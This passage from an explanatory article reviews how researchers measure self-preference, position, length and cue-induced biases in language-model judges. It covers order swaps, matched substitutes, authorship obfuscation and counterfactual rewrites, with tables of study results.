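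He also ran the same procedure on summaries that the judge had not written, which gives a useful check on what the remaining bias means:

| Judge | Own summaries: normal | Own summaries: poor | Other models' summaries: normal | Other models' summaries: poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.63 | 1.38 | 0.34 | 1.32 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.50 | 1.19 | 0.45 | 1.27 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.12 | 1.09 | 0.18 | 1.77 |

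The judges "favoured" other models' summaries over GPT-4's matched ones almost as much as they favoured their own, and sometimes more. If the method isolated self-preference, the two columns on the right would be close to zero. Only Llama 2's score for normal summaries is clearly higher for its own work, by 0.29. Most of the bias that remained after matching therefore did not depend on who wrote the summary.

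The matching was probably too loose. GPT-4's scores correlated at only 0.41 with the human ratings in SummEval, so people could rate two summaries considerably differently even when GPT-4 scored them alike. An emotional reaction and a deliberately bad summary by GPT-4 may also have quite different faults.

### Replacing the judge's losing answer

Roytburg and colleagues also compared how a judge treats its own answers with how it treats others', using the same test they ran on the gold-judge data. When the judge's own answer lost to a rival's according to an answer key or another reference, they replaced it with a third model's answer that had also lost and measured how far the judge's preference fell.

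Let $s_J(x, o, o_R)$ be the probability that judge $J$ gives to answer $o$ over the rival's answer $o_R$ on prompt $x$, averaged over both orders. With $o_J$ for the judge's own answer and $o_K$ for the substitute,

$$\text{excess} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,s_J(x, o_J, o_R) - s_J(x, o_K, o_R)\,\big]$$

where the average covers prompts on which both $o_J$ and $o_K$ lose to $o_R$. When several substitutes are available for a prompt, the researchers average over them.

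Suppose the rival's summary of the tram article correctly gives the line's opening year as 2031, while the judge's own summary gives 2029 and a third model's gives 2030. The judge assigns its own summary a 60% probability of being better than the rival's, and the third model's summary a 55% probability. The usual measure would record a 60% preference for a wrong answer. But the judge gives 55% to a wrong answer it didn't write, so the excess is only 5 percentage points. If it had given the third model's summary 20%, the excess would have been 40 points.

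Roytburg and colleagues applied this test to 37,448 comparisons from four earlier studies. These covered the mathematics, multiple-choice and programming tasks from Chen and colleagues, the gold-judge experiments, a reading comprehension test and the news summaries. They concluded that general judging error explains 89.6% of the measured self-preference bias, leaving 10.4% that may be favouritism.

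The average hides large differences between judges:

| Judge and task | Preference for its own losing answer | Excess, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 23.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, AlpacaEval | 43.5% | 22.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH500 | 54.1% | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 62.0% | 19.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B, MATH500 | 42.7% | 1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 32.9% | −4.7 |

The 89.6% matches the average percentage reduction across the 50 combinations of judge and task that don't involve news summaries. The researchers' summary for the ICML conference describes it as the share of reported instances without real self-preference, but their results don't support that reading, because the excess was still positive and statistically significant in 28 of all 54 combinations. When the excess is negative, the reduction is more than 100%, which raises the average. Capping these reductions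 at 100% gives an average of about 85%, so judging error still accounts for most of the measured bias.

The reductions averaged 99% on MATH500 but were smaller on some of the less objective tasks, at 79% on AlpacaEval's general instructions and 68% on TruthfulQA. This could mean more favouritism where answers are harder to check. It could also mean that the substitutes were a worse match there, because models rather than an answer key decided which answers had lost.

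Controlling for quality had a similar effect with newer judges. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* compared each judge's average score for its own story selections with its average score for others'. On a scale from 1 to 7, the raw difference ranged from +1.09 for Kimi K2.6 to −0.90 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The paper reports that the apparent self-preference disappeared under controls.

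### When the substitute is better or worse

Two answers can lose to the same rival by very different margins. Suppose the rival's answer has a quality of 8, the judge's own answer 7.5 and the substitute 5. In the logistic model, a fair judge prefers its own answer to the rival's 38% of the time and the substitute to the rival's 5% of the time. The excess is 33 points, even though the judge is unbiased. If the substitute were better than the judge's own answer, the excess would be negative.

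Roytburg and colleagues acknowledge this problem and ran several checks. Across judges and datasets, a judge's win rate correlated at 0.85 with the average win rate of the models that supplied its substitutes, so strong judges generally had strong substitutes. Leaving out substitutes from the judge's own model family, which it might also favour, barely changed the results.

They also repeated the analysis with narrower sets of substitutes. One version used only substitutes with the same final answer as the judge, and another used only the two models closest to the judge in overall accuracy. The table shows the excess in percentage points, averaged across mathematics, multiple choice and programming, for the three judges with the largest excess when all substitutes were included. Standard errors are in brackets.

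| Judge | All substitutes | Same wrong answer | Two models closest in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12.8 (1.7) | 7.9 (2.5) | 7.9 (3.8) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 11.6 (1.7) | 11.8 (2.4) | 3.9 (3.9) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.4 (1.8) | 13.5 (2.3) | 2.1 (3.2) |

The column for the same wrong answer shows that the excess remained for these three judges even when another model had made the same mistake. Something else about their own answers, perhaps the wording or the reasoning, also made a difference. The earlier experiments on checkable tasks had left open whether a judge prefers its own wrong answer only because it makes the same mistake when judging. If so, it should accept another model's answer with that mistake just as readily, and there should be no excess.

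The last column weakens the case for favouritism. When the substitutes came from models of similar accuracy, the excess shrank for all three judges, and only Qwen2.5-72B's remained clearly above zero. Part of the original excess may have arisen because these strong judges were compared with weaker models. Roytburg and colleagues consider the different versions consistent, but the estimates for individual judges vary considerably.

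The paper also measured how uncertain the judges were, using the entropy of each verdict, which is highest when the probabilities are 50–50. A judge's average uncertainty with its own losing answers correlated strongly (0.85) with its uncertainty with the substitutes. This supports the view that difficult questions cause many of the errors. It can't rule out favouritism, though, because a judge that gives its own answer 60% in one comparison and the substitute 40% in the other is equally uncertain in both.

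### Reasoning before the verdict, tested again

Chen and colleagues found that judges picked their own wrong answers less often if they reasoned first. Roytburg and colleagues repeated this experiment with substitutes to see whether reasoning reduces the excess or only the general error. Each cell shows the excess in percentage points, first for an immediate verdict and then for a verdict after reasoning.

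| Judge | MATH500 | MMLU | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −4.7 → −7.3 | 0.3 → −12.2 | 1.0 → 0.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.8 → 4.4 | 23.3 → 9.7 | 9.0 → 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.4 → 18.9 | 10.3 → −4.8 | 6.6 → 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −2.8 → 18.4 | 12.9 → 10.3 | 6.9 → 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12.4 → 8.3 | 17.1 → 10.3 | 0.5 → 2.3 |

With reasoning, the excess fell for all five judges on MMLU, and in 11 of 15 cases across the three tasks. The researchers call the evidence for reasoning limited and inconsistent, and say that self-preference rose overall on MMLU, but this is true only of the raw preference for losing answers, which rose for four of the five judges. On MMLU, reasoning seems to have made most of these judges more likely to accept wrong answers in general, while reducing the extra preference for their own.

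The results for mathematics are less encouraging, since the excess rose for three judges, but they are also noisy. Qwen2.5-14B's figure for immediate verdicts comes from only 28 losing answers, compared with 122 after reasoning, so the two conditions may not cover the same problems. Yang and colleagues also found no clear benefit from reasoning first on their matched pairs, where it sometimes raised the self-preference score slightly.

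### The news summaries again

Roytburg and colleagues used GPT-5 to determine which of two summaries of a CNN/DailyMail or XSUM article was better, after adjusting its prompt with a small human check. The judges were GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, as in the original study. The substitute summaries for GPT-4 came from DeepSeek-V3 and two versions of Llama-3.1-405B, and those for GPT-3.5 came from smaller Llama models.

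| Judge and collection | Losing summaries | Preference for its own | Preference for the substitutes | Excess, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, CNN/DailyMail | 59 | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |
| GPT-4, XSUM | 104 | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |
| GPT-3.5, CNN/DailyMail | 114 | 46.8% | 69.0% | −22.2 |
| GPT-3.5, XSUM | 173 | 50.0% | 69.8% | −19.8 |

Both judges strongly preferred the substitutes to their own losing summaries, even though GPT-5 had ranked the substitutes below the rival's summaries too. So where GPT-4 was wrong by GPT-5's standard, its errors don't suggest that it favoured its own work.

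GPT-4 could have a self-preference bias and still produce these results, because the models that supplied its substitutes are newer and their losing summaries may have been better than GPT-4's losing ones. In the logistic model, GPT-4's preferences on CNN/DailyMail correspond to sums of −0.03 for its own summaries and 0.71 for the substitutes. If GPT-4 had a self-preference bias of 0.5, the substitutes would have to be better than its own summaries by 1.24 to produce these figures, and nobody has measured whether they were.

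Using GPT-5 as the reference could push the results in the same direction. OpenAI developed GPT-5 and both judges. If GPT-5 favours OpenAI's summaries, a GPT-4 summary has to be worse than a DeepSeek summary to lose. Among the summaries that lost, a fair judge would then prefer DeepSeek's.

The test also covers only pairs in which the reference rates the judge's own summary as worse, so the reference must first rank one of the two accurate tram summaries below the other. If it applies the resident's priorities, the brief summary loses. A judge that wrote the brief summary and applies the editor's priorities will still prefer it, so the result depends on the substitute. If the substitute is another brief summary, the judge will probably rate it just as highly, and the excess will be close to zero. If it is a long summary with a wrong date, the judge will rate it much lower, and the judge's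 preference for brevity will look like self-preference.

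## Tests that need no measure of quality

Tests on matched answers depend on someone's view of which answers are equally good. Other tests avoid this by changing something that can't affect which answer is better and checking whether the judge's verdict changes. If it does, at least one of the verdicts was wrong, whatever the quality of the answers.

Suppose a judge picks the brief tram summary when it comes first, but picks the fuller one when the order is swapped. If one summary is better, the verdict for the other is wrong. If they are equally good, both verdicts are wrong. The editor and the resident would disagree about which verdict to reject, but they would have to agree that the judge made a mistake.

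This gives a minimum error rate without any measure of quality. Assume that one summary in each pair is better, and that the judge's choice reverses with the order on a share $F$ of pairs. On each of those pairs exactly one of the two verdicts is wrong, so the judge's overall error rate $e$ satisfies

$$\frac{F}{2} \le e \le 1 - \frac{F}{2}$$

If the verdict reverses on 40% of pairs, at least 20% of the verdicts are wrong. Up to 80% could be wrong, because the judge may be wrong both times on the other pairs.

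Software engineers use the same idea, called metamorphic testing, when they don't know a program's correct output. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a program that labels sentences as positive or negative. Its label shouldn't change when a synonym with the same sentiment replaces a word. If the synonym changes the sentiment, the test raises a false alarm. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports that some false alarms are unavoidable.

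### Which changes leave quality alone

| Change | Could it alter which answer is better? | What a changed verdict shows |
|---|---|---|
| Run the same prompt again | No | The judge's verdicts vary at random |
| Swap the order of the answers | No | Position affects the verdict, if random variation can't explain the change |
| Credit an answer to a different author | No | The label affects the verdict |
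| Replace a few words with synonyms | Possibly | Wording affects the verdict, perhaps for a good reason |
| Limit the length, paraphrase or restyle | Yes | Nothing about bias without further assumptions |

Author labels don't change the text, but they test only how a judge responds to a claim about authorship, as in the label experiment on news summaries.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that whether an edit is harmless also depends on what the judge has to assess. Making a text more formal shouldn't affect a verdict on whether its claims go beyond the evidence, but it should affect a verdict on its tone. The size of an edit doesn't show whether it is harmless, since changing "some" to "all" can reverse the correct verdict and rewriting a whole paragraph may not. In an example from *SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026) that applies directly to summaries,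 adding relevant detail should lower a score for concision but raise a score for coverage. Adding the residents' objections to the brief tram summary should therefore change both scores, but how it should affect an overall preference depends on how the two criteria are weighted.

### Making summaries equally long

Zarei and colleagues used 200 science articles that the Guardian published between July and October 2025, after the training cutoffs of the models in the study. Four models (GPT-OSS-120b, Kimi K2, GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-235B) summarised each article, aiming for a tenth of its length. Four judges each compared every pair of summaries of the same article in both orders, giving 2,400 verdicts per judge.

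The longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons, but many of the first drafts being compared were far too short. GLM's typical draft was only 23% of the target length, and GLM took part in half of the comparisons. A summary that short has to leave out much of what the others include, so a fair judge would often prefer the longer one.

The researchers then made the models revise each draft until it came within 10% of the target length, using a program to count the words and report the difference after each attempt. After this, the longer summary won only 57% of comparisons, and the average difference in length between winner and loser fell from 13 or 14 words to about one.

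The drop from 74% to 57% doesn't measure how much bias the length limit removed. When a draft was too short, the model received feedback suggesting that it add important details, so the revisions probably made the summaries more alike in content as well as length. The drop would therefore occur whether the judge favours long text or rewards only useful facts. The remaining 57% could also be justified if the models that write slightly longer summaries write slightly better ones. Zarei and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure controls length but doesn't guarantee that the content stays the same.

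Requiring equal lengths also removes a choice that matters to readers. If both tram summaries had to be 64 words long, the editor could no longer choose the brief one. Length limits can create a new imbalance, too. In RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, the designers required the better answer to be no longer than the worse one. Chen, Chen and colleagues found that, as a result, always picking the shorter answer was correct on 59.7% of pairs.

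Length can also predict a judge's behaviour without causing it. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), length and style were the strongest predictors of the gap between two Gemma judges' scores for the same text. The researchers shortened 24 texts to about 70% of their length while trying to keep every technical claim and number. The gap changed by only 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.21.

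### The summary next to the article

Order swaps don't require any of these assumptions. In Zarei and colleagues' study, where the summaries were made equal in length and judges could not declare a tie, swapping the order of the summaries reversed between 24% and 53% of the choices. The researchers also varied whether the article came before or after the summaries. The table shows how often each judge picked the same position in both orders.

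| Judge | Article before summaries: always first | Article before summaries: always second | Article after summaries: always first | Article after summaries: always second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3% | 1.0% | 7.2% | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7% | 17.3% | 10.2% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.4% | 11.7% | 8.4% | 40.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 19.3% | 5.9% | 11.3% | 12.3% |

The position next to the article had the advantage in seven of the eight cases. DeepSeek strongly favoured the first summary when the article came before the summaries and the second when it came after them, so testing only one layout would have given a misleading description of the model's position bias.

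Some reversals have nothing to do with order. The researchers ran identical prompts three times on 50 of the articles, with the article placed after the summaries. Without a tie option, GPT-OSS-120b's verdict differed between two runs 14.9% of the time. If order had no effect on this judge, swapping the order would be like running the prompt again, and about 15% of pairs would still reverse. In fact 23.7% reversed, so more than half of its reversals in this layout could be random variation. The reversals also split almost evenly between the two positions, as random ones would. For GPT-4o-mini, only 1.6% of verdicts changed between identical runs, while 45.9% reversed with the order, so chance explains very few of its reversals.

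*JudgeSense* (2026), which tests how judges respond to reworded instructions, recommends the same kind of baseline. Rewording made verdicts less consistent on all four tasks, after allowing for how often each of the 25 judges disagreed with itself.

Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges fall back on position when they can't tell which summary is better. We might then expect reversals mainly on pairs of very similar summaries, but the reversed pairs were only negligibly more similar in meaning than the rest (similarity scores of 0.876 against 0.868). This is weak evidence against the explanation, because summaries that differ considerably in content, like the two tram summaries, can still be hard to rank.

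The researchers also looked for circular preferences, where a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. At least one of those verdicts must be wrong, so this test needs no measure of quality either. They counted only sets of three summaries for which a judge gave the same verdicts when the order of the summaries was swapped, and at most 1.7% of these contained a circle. But no judge was that consistent on even half of the 800 sets, and in the worst case only 117 qualified. The test would also miss a judge that always prefers the longest summary, because its preferences would never be circular.

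### The judge that always declares a tie

When Zarei and colleagues added only a tie option to the simple preference question, disagreement between the two orders increased in six of eight cases. They counted a disagreement whenever a judge picked the same position in both orders or declared a tie in only one. DeepSeek almost never declared a tie, but its disagreement still rose from 53% to 70% when the article came first, because mentioning ties changed which summaries it picked.

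The researchers then had judges compare the summaries separately on informativeness, consistency with the article, coherence and fluency. Before comparing them, each judge wrote an assessment of each summary without naming a winner, and the same assessments appeared in the prompt for both orders. Disagreement was lowest among the criterion-by-criterion versions when judges had both these assessments and the option of a tie. The 44% to 65% reduction mentioned earlier is relative to criterion-by-criterion judging without assessments or ties, which was often less consistent than a simple forced choice. Compared with the forced choice, disagreement fell in seven of eight cases and rose from 28% to 36% for GPT-4o-mini with the article first.

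With both measures in place, the median disagreement was 42.7% on informativeness, 15.3% on consistency with the article, 10.3% on coherence and 4.0% on fluency. The low figure for fluency comes mostly from ties. The judges called fluency a tie in both orders on 59% to 98% of pairs, compared with 2% to 31% for informativeness, depending on the judge and layout. They may well be right that modern models write equally fluently. On informativeness they more often had to weigh one set of facts against another, like the cost and route of the tram line.

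A judge that declares a tie on every pair shows no disagreement between the two orders, but it is useless for choosing a summary. Zarei and colleagues therefore also report how often a judge names the same winner in both orders. With reflection and a tie option, judges did so in only 9% to 29% of comparisons. Even when GPT-4o-mini named a winner both times, it picked the same position rather than the same summary in 42% to 51% of cases, about the rate expected from random choice.

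A judge that always picks its own summary passes every order-swap test. Consistency rules out some kinds of error, but it can't distinguish a good judge from one that follows a fixed, irrelevant rule.

Chen, Chen and colleagues therefore measure two probabilities:

$$S = P(\text{verdict stays the same} \mid \text{the edit is harmless})$$

$$R = P(\text{verdict changes} \mid \text{the edit changes the correct verdict})$$

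The judge that always declares a tie has $S = 1$ and $R = 0$. The researchers tested how well seven judges could tell whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Human annotators decided which edits mattered. When the researchers set the judges' thresholds so that $S$ was at least 0.90, the average $S$ was 0.945 but $R$ was only 0.319. The judges rarely reacted to harmless edits, but they also missed about two thirds of the changes that should have altered the verdict. In summaries, planted errors can serve as such changes, at least for testing judgements of factual accuracy.

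Mathematical guarantees of consistency also don't show that a judge is correct. In *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026) compress a judge's scores and add random noise to limit how much a change such as reformatting can shift them. The guarantee covers the kinds of change they measured and any others whose effect is no larger. They define the ideal judgment as the one the judge would have given without the unwanted influence, and note that this judgment may still be wrong.

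### No self-preference in the science summaries

GPT-OSS-120b was the only model in Zarei and colleagues' study that both wrote and judged summaries. The researchers compared the win rate it gave its own summaries with the rate the other three judges gave them.

| Version | Own verdicts | Other judges' verdicts | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice, article first | 55.1% | 55.3% | −0.2 |
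| Forced choice, article last | 53.7% | 54.8% | −1.1 |
| Ties allowed, article first | 52.1% | 53.5% | −1.5 |
| Ties allowed, article last | 53.0% | 52.9% | +0.1 |

It was also slightly more willing to declare a tie when one of the summaries was its own. This test would probably have detected a large self-preference bias, but it could have missed a small one. Even if all the verdicts were independent, the 95% interval around each forced-choice difference would extend about 3.3 points either way. The true uncertainty is greater because the same summaries appear in many comparisons.

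Differences in taste could also hide a bias. The win rate one judge gave a model differed from the other judges' by 5.5 to 6 points on average, and by as much as 15.5. If GPT-OSS-120b's general taste lowered the win rate it gave its own summaries by five points and its self-preference raised it by five, the measured difference would be zero. Two of the other three judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, also come from OpenAI. If they favour GPT-OSS-120b's summaries, the comparison understates its self-preference.

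Swapping the order of the summaries shows that position affects a judge's verdict, but it can't show whether authorship does. Changing who wrote a summary would mean changing the text, so testing for an effect of authorship relies on a comparison with other judges. Unlike the rest of the study, that comparison depends on the other judges' tastes.

### Adding false authority or emotive wording

Other tests add a cue that shouldn't matter and check whether the judge's score changes. Some cues leave the answer's text unchanged. *Inside the Unfair Judge* placed notes around answers to questions from nine benchmarks. A note that most reviewers had found the answer unhelpful lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average score by 1.56 points on a 10-point scale. Crediting the answer to GPT-2, an old and weak model, lowered the score by 0.38, but crediting it to GPT-4 had almost no effect. A note that the answer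 had been carefully revised raised the score by about 0.8.

The notes don't change the answer, so if a judge's score changes when one is added, at least one of the two scores is wrong. But it might be reasonable for a judge to take the note into account. If 87% of reviewers really had found a summary unhelpful, someone unsure about its quality should probably lower their opinion of it. The experiment shows that the judge relies on an unverified claim, which is a problem if anyone can insert one, but it doesn't necessarily show that the judge is influenced by something irrelevant.

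Cues inside the text are harder to interpret. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark that covers 12 kinds of cue, including false authority, confident wording and emotive language. It uses pairs of answers from which people had already chosen the better one. For the stylistic cues, Gemini 2.0 Flash added the cue to the worse answer and removed or weakened it in the better one. A judge counted as biased if it then switched its choice from the better answer to the worse one.

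| Judge | Correct verdicts lost to false authority | Correct verdicts lost to emotive wording | Correct verdicts lost, all cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.1% | 5.5% | 10.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 5.8% | 3.0% | 12.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.9% | 10.6% | 22.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28.2% | 22.3% | 35.2% |

The percentages count only verdicts that went from right to wrong. Across all cues, 384 of Claude's verdicts did so, but 291 went from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell by only about two percentage points. Some verdicts would probably have changed without any cue, as some of GPT-OSS-120b's did between identical runs. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 1,087 verdicts became wrong and 118 became right, an imbalance too large to be due to chance.

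The benchmark can use answers of unequal quality, as long as the better one is still better after editing. To check this, Zhou and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compare the edited answers and kept a pair only if the model's choice matched the original human choice. This removed 120 of the 500 pairs testing false authority and 209 of the 500 testing length.

The filter can fail in two ways. If a cue makes Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdict wrong, the filter discards the pair even though the better answer is still better, so the benchmark loses some of the cases in which the cue works. If an edit does reverse the quality of the answers but Gemini's verdict doesn't reflect this, the pair stays in and a correct verdict counts as biased. The number of discarded pairs also isn't a measure of how often edits changed quality. For the gender and race cues, the filter removed 173 and 203 of the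 500 pairs, although the researchers had only added a statement such as "I am a woman" to the better answer.

Models sometimes miss changes of meaning in rewritten text. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) tested whether judges would approve passages with an altered claim, such as "often" changed to "always". The judges approved more of these passages when the alteration was part of a broader rewrite. In those rewrites, Gemma wrongly approved 61 of 77 passages and GLM 18 of 78. A checklist reduced Gemma's wrong approvals to 19 of 80.

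People are an imperfect check on whether a rewritten text is consistent with the original. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), four researchers considered 81.8% of rewritten claims consistent with the originals, but their agreement was low (a kappa of 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement).

One way around the problem is to add cues only to answers already known to be right or wrong. In *BIASSCOPE*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) validated the cues they discovered on questions with objectively correct answers. If a cue makes a wrong answer more persuasive but leaves it wrong, a judge that switches to it has made a mistake. With these cues, Llama-3.1-8B's error rate rose from 41.7% to 52.5% on average.

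When two summaries are both accurate, there is no fixed standard for which is better. JudgeBiasBench treats a preference for concrete details as a bias, but replacing "£310 million" with "a large sum" in a summary about trams makes it less informative. Adding an invented source makes a summary less faithful, so a judge that rewards it has made an error. Emotive wording is a less clear case, because an editor at one publication might reject it and another publication might want it.

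### Disguising who wrote the text

In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng edited answers to make it harder for judges to recognise their own. They used multiple-choice questions about long passages, so they could check against an answer key whether a judge had wrongly preferred its own answer. For each question, another model, Llama-3.3-70B, replaced two words in the judge's own explanation with synonyms.

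This small change made judges more accurate when their own answer was wrong. Mistral Small's accuracy on those pairs rose from 26.8% to 33.5%, and Kimi K2's from 28.8% to 32.2%. But if the synonyms made the explanations slightly worse, any judge would like them less. The researchers therefore had other judges evaluate the same edited answers. In simplified form,

$$\Delta_{\text{own}} = \text{effect of disguise} + \text{effect on quality}$$

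$$\Delta_{\text{others}} = \text{effect on quality}$$

If all judges respond equally to a change in quality, subtracting the second change from the first leaves the effect of the disguise. The edits affected judges significantly more when the answers were their own. Mahbub and Feng also collected 2,500 human judgments of 500 edited answers and found that people could not detect a difference in quality.

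This is better evidence than a rewrite without a control, but it doesn't show that recognition causes the preference. Synonyms also make a text less predictable to the model that wrote it, and a judge could favour familiar wording without identifying its author. In additional tests, overall recognition fell only slightly, from 8.3% to 7.1% for Mistral Small and from 67.0% to 65.9% for Kimi K2.

The researchers next had each judge paraphrase the rival's answer, so that both answers would be in the judge's style. This increased self-preference. Their explanation is that the judge then picked the answer it agreed with, but the paraphrases may also have weakened the rival's explanations. The human check covered the synonym swaps but not the paraphrases.

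For programming tasks, they restyled the code and discarded versions whose output had changed. A program could therefore check that the restyled code still did the same job. A summary has no equivalent test. Changing "residents object" to "residents complain" in the tram summary swaps near-synonyms but makes the residents sound less reasonable.

### Comparing rewrites with rewrites

Rewriting a text to change one feature usually changes others too. A model asked to make a review more positive may also correct its spelling. If a judge then scores the new version higher, the spelling could be the reason. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by rewriting the text twice. The second rewrite restores the original feature, and *RATE* compares the two rewrites, leaving out the original text.

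Let $y$ be a text with the feature, and let $R$ be the score. Write $y_0$ for the version without the feature, and $y_{01}$ for the version in which a second rewrite puts it back. The usual comparison and the corrected one are

$$R(y) - R(y_0) \qquad \text{and} \qquad R(y_{01}) - R(y_0)$$

In one test, the researchers added spelling mistakes only to film reviews that began with a vowel. Starting with a vowel shouldn't affect the score. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. The usual comparison, between the original and the rewrite, would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. When GPT-4o rewrote the review again to restore the initial vowel, the spelling stayed correct and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites therefore gives an effect of zero.

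Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the right average effect under two assumptions. The accidental changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must add to the effect of the feature. When they applied the method to several reward models, the estimated effect of length was much smaller than the estimate from a simple comparison of long and short answers. They concluded that much of the apparent length bias may come from other differences between those answers.

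Summaries could easily break the assumption about direction. A model that shortens the fuller tram summary might drop the residents' objections. If it then has to lengthen the result without seeing the article, it can only add padding or invent facts. The comparison would then measure how the judge responds to padding, even though the original was longer because it contained more real information. If the model starts from the brief summary, it might invent facts when lengthening it and remove them when shortening it again.

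The method also can't isolate authorship. If a model rewrites Llama's summary in GPT-4's style and then back into Llama's, the rewriting model has chosen the words of both versions, so neither is Llama's own work. Researchers could still use the two versions to estimate how a judge responds to Llama's style, but they couldn't tell whether that style makes a news summary better.
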